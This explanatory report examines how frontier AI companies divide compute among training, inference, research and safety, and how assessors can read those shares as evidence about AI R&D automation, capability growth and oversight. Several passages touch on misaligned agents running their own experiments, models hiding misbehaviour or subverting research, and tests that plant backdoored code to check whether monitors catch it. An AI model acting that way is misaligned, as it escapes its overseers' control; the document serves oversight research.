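# Assessing how frontier AI companies allocate computing power, as evidence about risk

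## What an AI company's computing power is used for

Compute is the AI industry's word for computing power, which comes from large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, buy or rent hundreds of thousands of these chips. They use them to train new models, run research experiments, answer customers' requests, run AI agents for their own staff and do safety work. A company's compute allocation is how it divides its compute among these uses over a stated period.

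Researchers, evaluators and some of the companies treat how computing power is allocated as evidence about risk. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) names this allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow, along with the share of AI research that AI performs and the quality of human oversight of AI agents. Computing power is appealing as evidence partly because chips are physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, whereas inspectors can count chips, and only one user can occupy a chip at a time.

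### One model, from idea to service

A new model begins as a set of mostly untested ideas about network design, data or training method, which researchers first try on small models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes progress at this stage as the joint product of people, who supply the ideas and code, and chips, which run the tests, so that a shortage of either limits the value of the other. Small training runs also help forecast the results of large ones. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team works on this, and Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes its job as reducing uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

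Alongside the experiments, the company uses existing models to write and filter text for the new model to learn from. It also trains some models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the final training runs for released models accounted for less than a quarter of research compute spending at each of the three companies they could examine.

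The final training run has two main stages. In pre-training, thousands of connected chips run a huge body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards what scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Much of the compute for reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts, which is the same operation as answering a customer.

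Companies have been using a larger share of their training compute for the later stage. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues, estimated that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 on examples took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later stage. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the leading companies had shifted their focus to scaling up reinforcement learning.

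Before release, the company tests the model for ability, dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour. After release, the company runs the model to answer customers' requests. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and the computing power it needs depends on the model's size and how many copies run at once. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose regular disclosure of compute use. They separate the compute that serves customers (external inference) from the compute for safeguard classifiers, models that monitor the traffic for misuse.

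The company also runs the same model internally. This internal inference covers coding and research agents for the staff, and Dean and Larsen also include evaluations and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. An agent may itself start an experiment or a training job. The compute for that job is separate from the compute that runs the agent and can be far larger, so their proposed log would link each job to the agent that launched it. The last category, idle capacity, consists of spare chips kept to replace failed ones, downtime, and new racks not yet in use.

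These uses partly overlap. For example, some customer conversations later become training data, so the same hour of chip time can both serve a customer and produce data for training.

### Chip time, arithmetic and money

People measure compute in GPU-hours, FLOP or money. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip, but the term loosely covers Google's and Amazon's own designs as well. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total FLOP for a job measures how much calculation it took. Money is the unit companies use in their accounts.

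The training of DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has been measured in both GPU-hours and dollars. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for the full training, on H800 chips, a variant of Nvidia's H100. *How DeepSeek Did It* gives a price of $5.6 million for the same run, or about $2 per GPU-hour. That price excludes failed runs, salaries, data and the rest of the research, so it is a poor guide to what the model cost to develop.

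Getting from chip time to FLOP takes two more numbers: the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the fraction of that peak it achieves on useful work. Take 100,000 H100s running for a week, with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation:

- 100,000 chips × 168 hours = 16.8 million GPU-hours
- 16.8 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

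At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the week costs between $25 million and $50 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which this cluster would exceed in about three days. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, relays company statements that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. The same cluster would take about four weeks to perform 10^26 FLOP.

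Utilisation is the uncertain figure in this calculation. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At 10%, the week above would yield a quarter of the arithmetic for the same bill. An assessor can also estimate the total without utilisation, by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) in the model by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trained on, and then by six. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An assessor can therefore expect the FLOP figure to be off by tens of per cent, even for a single documented model.

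The choice of unit also changes the shares. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Suppose a company gives 10 million GPU-hours to experiments at 20% utilisation and another 10 million to a final run at 40%. The final run accounts for half the chip time but two thirds of the FLOP. Comparing one company's share of spending with another's share of FLOP could therefore show a difference where none exists.

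Companies also own or rent different kinds of chips, so their total computing power is usually expressed in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second. On this scale an Amazon Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 of an H100 and an Nvidia GB200 as 2.53. The worked conversion above used the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is half the 8-bit figure, and mixing the two doubles or halves the answer.

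Peak arithmetic speed also doesn't fully measure a chip's usefulness, because serving a model depends heavily on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold (listed in *Our latest work*), so a count in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in capacity.

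Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing power. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but a dollar buys different amounts of chip time under different contracts, and large customers with long commitments probably pay less than the market rate.

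### Where the uses compete

Chips are scarce, and demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to a May 2026 estimate summarised in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2025 that leading companies have an "ongoing internal competition for compute resources", since computing power used for research is unavailable for deployment. He wondered whether the companies run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT.

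At least one company, DeepSeek, wrote in early 2025 that it used all the machines in its serving system to answer users at peak hours and moved some of them to research and training at night. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's text.

A ChinaTalk reader objected that the big laboratories do not work this way. According to the reader, each research team gets a computing budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips busy around the clock, so low chatbot use overnight frees no chips for research. The reader gives no evidence, but the two accounts are compatible because they can describe different time scales. Budgets may be fixed from hour to hour, while research and customer use still draw on the same supply of chips when managers set the next quarter's budgets.

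Some chips cannot change jobs even then, or only at a loss:

- **Training clusters.** A large pre-training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, usually on one site. The same number of chips scattered across regions can serve customers perfectly well and would be a poor substitute for the cluster.
- **Capacity in partners' clouds.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI notes that the developer may lack operational control over these chips and so be unable to move them to research. Whether to count them at all changes its estimates of the two companies' compute by around 10% to 25%.
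- **Specialised chips.** Some newer designs build a particular model architecture into the silicon. They can run that kind of model quickly, but they are of little use to a researcher who wants to try a different one.

A fall in one use is therefore weak evidence of a rise in another, unless the assessor knows that the chips could move.

### Epoch AI's case for an even split

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a company should use comparable amounts of computing power for training and inference. The essay starts from the coincidence that the two amounts came out close to equal for OpenAI. At the time, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A modern model was trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took about three times as much computing power as an inference token.

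Epoch AI's explanation is that a company can reach the same performance in two ways. It can train a small model for longer, so that each later answer takes less computing power, or it can use less for training and more per answer, for instance by having the model reason at length or try many times and keep the best attempt. As a rule of thumb, using ten times more computing power for one cuts the amount needed for the other by a factor of ten. If a company uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, it can raise training to 10 and cut inference to 10, which reduces the total from 101 to 20 without users noticing a difference.

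The rule of thumb need not be exact. Suppose performance stays constant when training compute rises by β orders of magnitude and inference compute falls by α. Starting from amounts T and I, making s times this trade changes the total from T + I to T·10^(βs) + I·10^(−αs). If T and I already minimize the total, its derivative at s = 0 is zero, so βT = αI. Training should then get α/(α+β) of the total and inference β/(α+β).

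With β = 1 and α = 2, the best split of a budget of 300 is 200 for training and 100 for inference. An even split would waste some of the budget. Starting from 150 each, raising training by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cutting inference by 0.2 lowers the total to about 283 with no loss of performance. The same change from 200 and 100 raises the total to 315.

Training could use ten times as much computing power as inference, or the reverse, only if α and β differed tenfold, and they are not close to that for the known techniques. Epoch AI cites a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, which found that training smaller models on more data trades about 1.2 orders of magnitude of training compute for 0.7 of inference compute. Making repeated attempts, when checking the answers takes little computing power, trades about 3 orders of magnitude of training compute for 6 of inference compute. With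 these figures, the formula puts training at 37% and 67% of the total, respectively.

The model assumes that companies can keep trading off training and inference compute near their current allocation. Epoch AI says this assumption is most likely to fail because the techniques for doing so run out. A company might have done all it can to reduce the compute each answer needs and still face so much demand that inference takes up most of its compute. The model also assumes that a company can foresee demand, which no company can do.

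Another difficulty is that the trade-off involves the training of the model that customers use, whereas most research compute goes into experiments. In Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. These figures look roughly equal, but the first covers all research. If final training runs were a small part of it, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic spent several times more on inference than on the training that the argument is about. The argument is best used as a loose prior, under which a ratio of ten to one needs special explanation but a split of 60 to 40 in either direction does not.

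### The assessor's task

Using a company's compute allocation as evidence starts with a question about risk, because the figures that bear on how far AI has taken over AI research are different from those that bear on how much effort safety work receives. Before looking at any numbers, the assessor defines the categories that the question requires, along with the unit, the period and the total of which each share is a part. The assessor then estimates each share, with a range, from public records or the company's own figures. The next step is to check the estimate, which can be difficult. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), but the number of chips is easier to verify than what each job on them was for. The assessor can interpret the result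 only after this check, by asking, for example, whether a larger research share reflects faster automation, a new cluster or a slow quarter for sales.

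## Choosing the risk question the allocation should answer

A company that triples its research compute may be able to develop more capable models sooner, but the increase doesn't show whether people or AI agents are doing the research. Most of what researchers and evaluators hope to learn from an allocation falls under four questions:

| Risk question | Figures to compare |
|---|---|
| How far has AI taken over AI research? | Internal inference with external inference |
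| How fast could capabilities grow? | Research compute with its amount in an earlier period |
| Is safety work keeping pace? | Safety compute with all research compute, and with its amount in an earlier period |
| Does the company use stronger models than it releases? | Internal inference on unreleased models with all internal inference |

### How far AI has taken over AI research

Internal inference should rise as AI takes over more of a company's research. A researcher writing code by hand needs hardly any compute, but when an agent writes the code, the company has to run a model, and that chip time counts as internal inference.

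Internal inference also rises when a company grows. You estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so Anthropic's internal inference could quadruple in a year without any change in how its staff work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest comparing internal inference with external inference to help separate automation from growth. Suppose internal inference rises from 5 units to 20 while external inference rises from 40 to 160. Both quadruple, and the ratio stays at one to eight. If internal inference had instead reached 60, the ratio would be three to eight, and growth alone would not explain the increase.

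A higher ratio can still have innocent explanations. Dean and Larsen's definition includes evaluations and reinforcement-learning attempts, so a long training run can raise the ratio even if staff work exactly as before. The company may have found a way to answer customers with less computing power, or lost some of them. Staff may also leave agents running on trivial jobs because they don't pay the bill. Fast growth in customer use can also hide automation. If staff use of agents triples while customer use quadruples, the ratio falls. An assessor should therefore ask for internal inference excluding evaluations and training attempts, and look at the amounts of internal and customer inference as well as the ratio.

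Chan and colleagues call this measure the distribution of compute usage, the twelfth of 14 metrics they propose for tracking the automation of AI research. It covers the FLOP a company uses for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. They rate its feasibility as moderate to high, because companies probably already track their compute closely to control costs and plan ahead. A large pre-training run, for instance, requires months of planning and reserved hardware. The main difficulty is sorting the work into categories. They suggest that one automatic classifier could label the jobs staff submit to a cluster and another the logs of agents and chats.

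They recommend that companies collect these figures and that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. Confidentiality matters because the figures reveal a company's resources and research productivity to competitors. In the meantime, outside research groups can make estimates from public records, but estimates based on spending don't show in detail how a company uses its chips.

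Metric 13, the capital share of research spending, is the percentage of a company's total research and development spending that goes on compute:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

Compute's share of research spending should rise as companies pay for chips to do work that people used to do, because total spending includes salaries and other costs. Chan and colleagues rate this measure as highly feasible, since companies already record research spending for budgets and tax, and they consider it less sensitive than the distribution of compute. The measure's weakness is that larger training runs, higher chip prices and waste also raise it.

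A training run can easily raise the capital share more than automation does. A company that spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. If agents replace $200 million of staff work at the same cost, the share rises to 84%. If the company automates nothing and adds a $2 billion training run, the share rises to 86%. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the metric together with the distribution of compute, which would show whether the extra money went on inference or training.

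Neither metric distinguishes experiments designed by people from those designed by agents. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) proposed that companies report how much compute they use for experiments designed and coded by people and how much for those designed and coded by AI. It also proposed comparing the cost of running models for AI research with researchers' salaries. That comparison leaves out the cost of training runs, so it avoids the problem in the example above.

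Their guide covers the risk reports that companies write about models in internal use, and it organises the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. The compute figures come under means, as signs of whether a model could do serious harm if it tried. To use them, a company would need a rule for mixed cases, which are probably common, such as when a researcher chooses the idea, an agent writes the code and both revise it. The company would also have to decide how to count ordinary scripts that launch hundreds of runs with slightly different settings, which engineers used long before they had AI agents.

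*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes a narrower figure, the compute that agents can allocate to experiments without a person's approval. Suppose a company uses 1,000 GPU-hours to run its agents, and the agents design experiments that take 50,000 GPU-hours. A person has to approve 45,000 of those hours, and the agents can allocate the other 5,000 themselves. The 50,000 figure is the best guide to how much of the experimental work AI designs, but the 5,000 figure matters more to an assessor who worries that a misaligned agent, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could run its own experiments.

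### How fast capabilities could grow

With more research compute, a company can run more experiments or larger ones, find more improvements, and apply them in a bigger final training run. Tadepalli expresses the first part of this argument with a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software progress means improvements in algorithms and data, and research labour includes work by AI. Under this formula, doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%, while doubling both compute and labour doubles the rate of progress. A company with a hundredth of the compute would need about 43 times the labour to progress at the same rate. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI researchers similarly think a company employing all the world's most brilliant people but with "100x less compute" would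 probably make less progress than companies do today.

The formula also links growth in research compute to automation. The progress gained from one extra chip is proportional to (labour ÷ compute)^0.55, so extra chips become more valuable when AI adds to research labour. If AI quadruples research labour, the company can quadruple its research compute before the value of an extra chip falls back to its starting level. Tadepalli argues that AI help gives a company a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion. A rise in research compute could then be partly a result of automation, as well as a cause of faster progress.

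For this question, the amount of research compute matters more than its share of the total. If a company's total compute quadruples while research's share falls from 60% to 40%, research compute still grows by a factor of 2.7. With the same labour, the formula implies that progress would be about 55% faster.

More research compute may have little effect on capabilities. New chips can be poorly utilised, and a failed training run can take as many GPU-hours as a successful one. Some research is meant to make existing models cheaper to serve. A company that is behind may use a lot of compute to rediscover what its competitors already know, which improves its own models without advancing the frontier.

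*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a disagreement among researchers about how tightly compute limits AI progress. Some expect automated researchers to find algorithms that produce better automated researchers, in a loop that could compress several years of progress into one. Others think something will block the loop, such as a shortage of compute for experiments or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If compute is the bottleneck, the amount a company allocates to research is a fairly good guide to how fast it can improve its AI. But if AI learns to get much more out of each experiment, capabilities could accelerate while research compute stays flat, and an assessor who relied on research compute would be falsely reassured.

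The historical record does little to settle the matter. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of past software progress by almost a factor of ten. Better data may account for most of the progress, and a few changes that help more at larger scale may account for much of the rest. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some measured software progress may therefore come from building bigger models, so the assessor should ask for separate compute figures for final training runs and experiments. Even then, the figures are much better evidence of whether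 a company could speed up than of how fast it will progress.

### Whether safety work is keeping pace

If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards against them. Chan and colleagues give one reason this might happen. Safety is harder to measure, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour, so safety research may be harder to speed up. Safety researchers also need compute to run evaluations, train test models and study how models work internally. If nearly all of a company's new chips go to capabilities work, safety research could fall behind because researchers can't run enough experiments.

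The share of compute spent on safety can fall while the absolute amount rises. Suppose research compute grows from 100 units to 400, and the part used for safety grows from 8 to 20. Safety researchers have two and a half times as much compute, but their share has fallen from 8% to 5%. Whether that is a problem depends on how the need for safety work grows. If each new model needs roughly the same set of tests, the absolute amount is the better guide. If every new training method introduces new ways to fail, safety work has to grow along with capabilities work, and the falling share is a warning sign.

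When the safety share rises, the assessor has to check for explanations that would make the rise no longer reassuring. The company may have finished a large training run. If research compute drops from 400 units to 250 while safety stays at 20, the share returns to 8% with no new safety work. The company may also have relabelled existing projects, or run one evaluation that used a lot of compute that week. A fall can be equally uninformative if safety researchers have found a way to run the same tests with less compute.

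The share of compute used for safety is also a poor measure of total safety effort. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company cautioned that the percentage does not measure its overall commitment, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. A company could have a third of its researchers working on safety and still report that safety uses less than 10% of its research compute.

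The number of researchers on each team, part of metric 11 in Chan and colleagues' list, would help fill that gap. They also suggest comparing how well AI performs on safety and capabilities research tasks, and asking both kinds of team how much AI speeds them up. Those comparisons address pace more directly because they concern how quickly the work gets done. Compute is still worth tracking as a possible constraint. If safety researchers have to wait weeks for chips, AI agents that write their experiments faster won't help much.

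### Whether stronger models are in use inside the company

Companies commonly use a new model internally before they release it. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

During that time the company may be relying on a model that outsiders can't test. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights, so misbehaviour could do more damage than in a customer's chat window. Staff may also use versions without the usual safety filters. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that research fellows Alan Chan, the first author of *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, and Sam Manning say that many times "internal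 safeguards have not been deployed".

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, but largely let the companies decide what the resulting reports contain. Delaney and colleagues propose a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with quarterly reports as a backstop.

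The relevant measure for an assessor is the share of internal inference that runs on unreleased models. If it rises, more of the company's research depends on systems the public has not seen. The figure has to exclude attempts made during reinforcement learning, because a model in training is normally unreleased and may generate an enormous number of them. Testing before a launch will also raise the share for a few weeks, and some unreleased models are small experiments weaker than the public product. A figure covering several months, broken down by model, would be much more informative than a snapshot. The breakdown should also list any released models that staff use with weaker safeguards or wider access, since Delaney and colleagues treat those as an internal risk too.

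Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that as progress speeds up, the same delay in months will mean a larger difference in ability. The delay may also grow, because a release takes work on safeguards, user interfaces, cloud partnerships and legal review that internal research doesn't need. Companies may also fear a public or government reaction if every release threatens more jobs. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may hold back models that speed up AI research to avoid helping competitors.

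In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimated the gap at Anthropic from a chart that METR, an independent evaluator, published in November 2026. Between late February and late September, the best internal model was ahead of the best public one by an average of about 5 points on the chart's capability index. Seven months is too short a period to show whether the gap is widening as Patel expects.

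Both writers want to restrict internal use. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Starting from that proposal, Patel would require companies to make the model publicly available for at least 90 days first.

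One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Patel replies that a company that can't control a model well enough for public release certainly shouldn't let that model build its successor, and that internal research requires solving all the problems that public release does, and more.

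That reply is convincing for models that might act against their developers, but weaker for misuse. A public model has to withstand many strangers, some of them looking for help with a weapon, while an internal model serves far fewer people, whom the company can vet and monitor. So a company could reasonably decide that a model is ready for its researchers but not for the public. The reply also depends on the company's internal monitoring being no better than the monitoring it could offer in public, which an assessor would have to check.

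Compute figures add to this argument by showing how much a company uses its stronger model internally, which a capability gap can't show. A lead of 5 points has different implications for risk if that model accounts for 1% of internal inference than if it accounts for 90%.

### Whether other measures would be more direct

Sceptics can fairly ask why an assessor should study compute, which is an input, when the worry is what models can do and whether people can control them. Two companies could allocate the same amount of compute to agents even though one checks the agents' work carefully and the other approves it unread.

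Pistillo and colleagues similarly criticize measures of how much work agents do, such as their share of code, because the connection to research progress is uncertain and the measures have saturated or soon will. They give the example of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, in which about 10,000 agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Reading that much text would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work. When agents produce so much more than people can read, a further rise in the ratio of AI work to human work provides little information.

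For oversight, they propose planting deliberate flaws in agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measuring how many get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. They would also measure how long staff take to deal with a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An assessor whose main concern is oversight should prefer these measures to any compute figure. Even so, Pistillo and colleagues single out the compute that agents can use at their own discretion as especially important to track, because it limits what a misaligned agent could do.

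Another weakness is that many of Chan and colleagues' metrics lag behind events, as they acknowledge, because the metrics record automation that has already happened. The metrics may also miss the most important change. If AI did almost all of the research but people still had to choose its direction, automating that last step could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the figures. Delaney and colleagues describe reports on automation as a leading indicator of capabilities. The two views are compatible if automation shows up in the figures before the more capable models it helps to build appear.

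Because of such gaps, Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly. Their 14 metrics fall into four groups:

- Experiments: AI performance on research tasks; AI compared with people and with mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; misalignment evaluations; and gains in compute efficiency.
- Surveys: staff views on AI use and productivity, and the role of AI in high-stakes decisions.
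- Records of daily work: how researchers spend their time, defects in AI-generated work that people did or did not review, and attempts by AI to subvert research.
- Company records: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the distribution of compute, the capital share, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do.

Compute allocation adds the most to capability tests when several explanations fit the same result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers why Anthropic's scores jumped in 2026. The jump might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up. It might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it could not keep increasing at the same rate. Its models might have learned general skills that carry over to many tasks, or AI might have made its researchers much more productive, though Todd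 doubts this last explanation. An unusually large training run would show up in the compute used for final training. A sharp rise in agents' share of internal inference would fit the productivity explanation better, but would not prove it. A fluke might not change either measure.

Staff surveys have the opposite weakness. They ask directly about productivity, but the answers are hard to interpret. People may overrate a new tool, or stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how much interpretations can differ. Anthropic had written that doubling its overall rate of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed. If the fourfold figure means that each person works four times as fast, doubling progress would take a speed-up of about 40 times. Redwood Research guesses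 that 5 times would be enough. An allocation can't settle that disagreement, but it can show whether staff who report large gains are running many more agents, and whether they have the chips to test what the agents produce.

Access to more kinds of evidence does not guarantee a clear answer. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that much of the confidential evidence they saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what they had found most informative.

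## Sorting the work into categories

A company's records can show how many chips a job used and for how long, but someone still has to decide what kind of work it was. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an invented database of jobs. One entry lists 96,000 GPU-hours, a training script and a collection of web text, and is plainly capabilities work. Another lists 12,400 GPU-hours, an evaluation script and a set of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models. Those 12,400 GPU-hours would count as safety compute if the job tested whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but not if it checked whether new tasks were hard enough to be useful for training the next model.

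Decisions like this change small categories far more, in percentage terms, than large ones. Suppose a company uses 94 units of research compute for capabilities and 6 for safety. If it relabels 6 of the capabilities units as safety, the capabilities figure falls by about 6%, which an assessor might dismiss as noise, while the safety figure doubles. Every estimate, trend or limit based on the safety figure is just as sensitive, so an assessor needs to know the sorting rule before looking at the numbers.

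Two sets of rules appeared on 17 November 2026, one in Dean and Larsen's disclosure proposal and the other in Westover and Sheffield (2026), *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* Both are meant for "pacing", which means deliberately controlling how fast AI develops, here by restricting the compute that companies use for capabilities. Westover and Sheffield thank Larsen for comments on a draft, so agreement between the two sets of rules is not independent support for either.

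### A ledger with six lines

Dean and Larsen propose that a company log every job with its GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code and datasets. For inference, it would include the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to retain the user's data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and the company would add an estimate of idle compute.

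The result is a ledger like the one below. The percentages are an invented example and describe no real company.

| Category | What it covers | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answering requests through websites, desktop tools and the interface for other companies' software | 19% |
| Customer traffic later trained on | Requests and answers that the company reuses to improve its models | 2% |
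| Safeguard classifiers | Models that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | Experiments on algorithms and data, data generation and filtering, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these | 64% |
| Non-capabilities research | Research with minimal effects on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use | 7% |

The traffic that the company trains on is part of external inference, but the lines add up to 100% only if its 2% is separate from the 19% for external inference. External inference then totals 21%. Dean and Larsen's 66% total for capabilities is the 64% for research plus this 2%.

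The published ledger has no separate line for internal inference. It would therefore help answer questions about capability growth and safety effort, but not about how far AI has taken over research or whether staff use stronger models than the public can. The log records internal inference separately, so a company could disclose these figures without collecting new data.

The capabilities line is also too broad for some purposes, because it combines final training runs with experiments. Epoch AI found that final runs were a small part of research spending, so most of a real company's capabilities line would probably be experiments, data generation and models it never releases. To tell whether a rise came from one big training run, an assessor would need the company to report final runs separately.

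### Counting too much as capabilities

Westover and Sheffield begin with two requirements for a definition of "capabilities activities." Restricting the compute it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the label. The definition should also be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on what it covers, even if they disagree about how much a particular activity helps capabilities.

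The simplest definition that meets these aims is to count everything an AI company does as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield think a narrower one may be worth the extra complexity because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because it protects outside access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their definition therefore exempts many types of work, including what they call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest removing one or both of those exemptions if the definition proves too hard to apply.

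In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much work as capabilities than too little. Counting a harmless project as capabilities somewhat limits how a company can use its chips, but exempting a project that speeds up AI progress defeats the main purpose of the restriction. Dean and Larsen similarly count work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities.

Westover and Sheffield add that the classification of an activity matters little if it uses very little compute. That is reasonable for estimating a rough total, but the amount of compute an activity uses doesn't measure its importance. An experiment that uses little compute can produce an idea that makes every later training run more efficient. The company would still need a lot of compute to apply the idea at scale, though, and that compute would count as capabilities.

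### Hard cases

Generating rollouts, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, is a form of inference, and a company could truthfully report it that way. Dean and Larsen class rollouts as internal inference, but they count internal inference as capabilities when it helps to train more capable models, as most rollouts do. Westover and Sheffield's preference for over-counting would also put these rollouts under capabilities. Rollouts take far too much compute to ignore. If they made up 20 of the 64 percentage points in the example, reporting them as inference would cut capabilities research to 44%, even though the company's use of its chips hadn't changed.

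Some rollouts are part of safety experiments. For instance, researchers might train a small model to misbehave so they can study how to detect misbehavior. Under Dean and Larsen's wording, a company can count those rollouts as safety if the work has no significant effect on capabilities.

Alignment training is harder to classify because it often improves the product. A model that follows instructions faithfully, or admits when it doesn't know something, is both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen's rule explicitly counts this training as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield exempt only narrow safety work and would rather over-count, so they would probably do the same. Without such a rule, a company could label almost any chatbot improvement as alignment training. The rule may still seem perverse to the staff who do this training, since their work stops counting as safety once it makes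 the model more useful.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Dean and Larsen class all evaluations as internal inference, which they then divide by its effect on capabilities. If the company runs a test before release and uses it only to decide which safeguards the model needs, the test belongs on the safety side. But a difficult hacking test also measures programming skill, and if researchers use the scores to choose between training methods, the test is part of capabilities research. Under Westover and Sheffield's approach, a test with both uses would probably count as capabilities because it is a doubtful case. The assessor has to classify a test by who received the results and what they did with them, not by its name.

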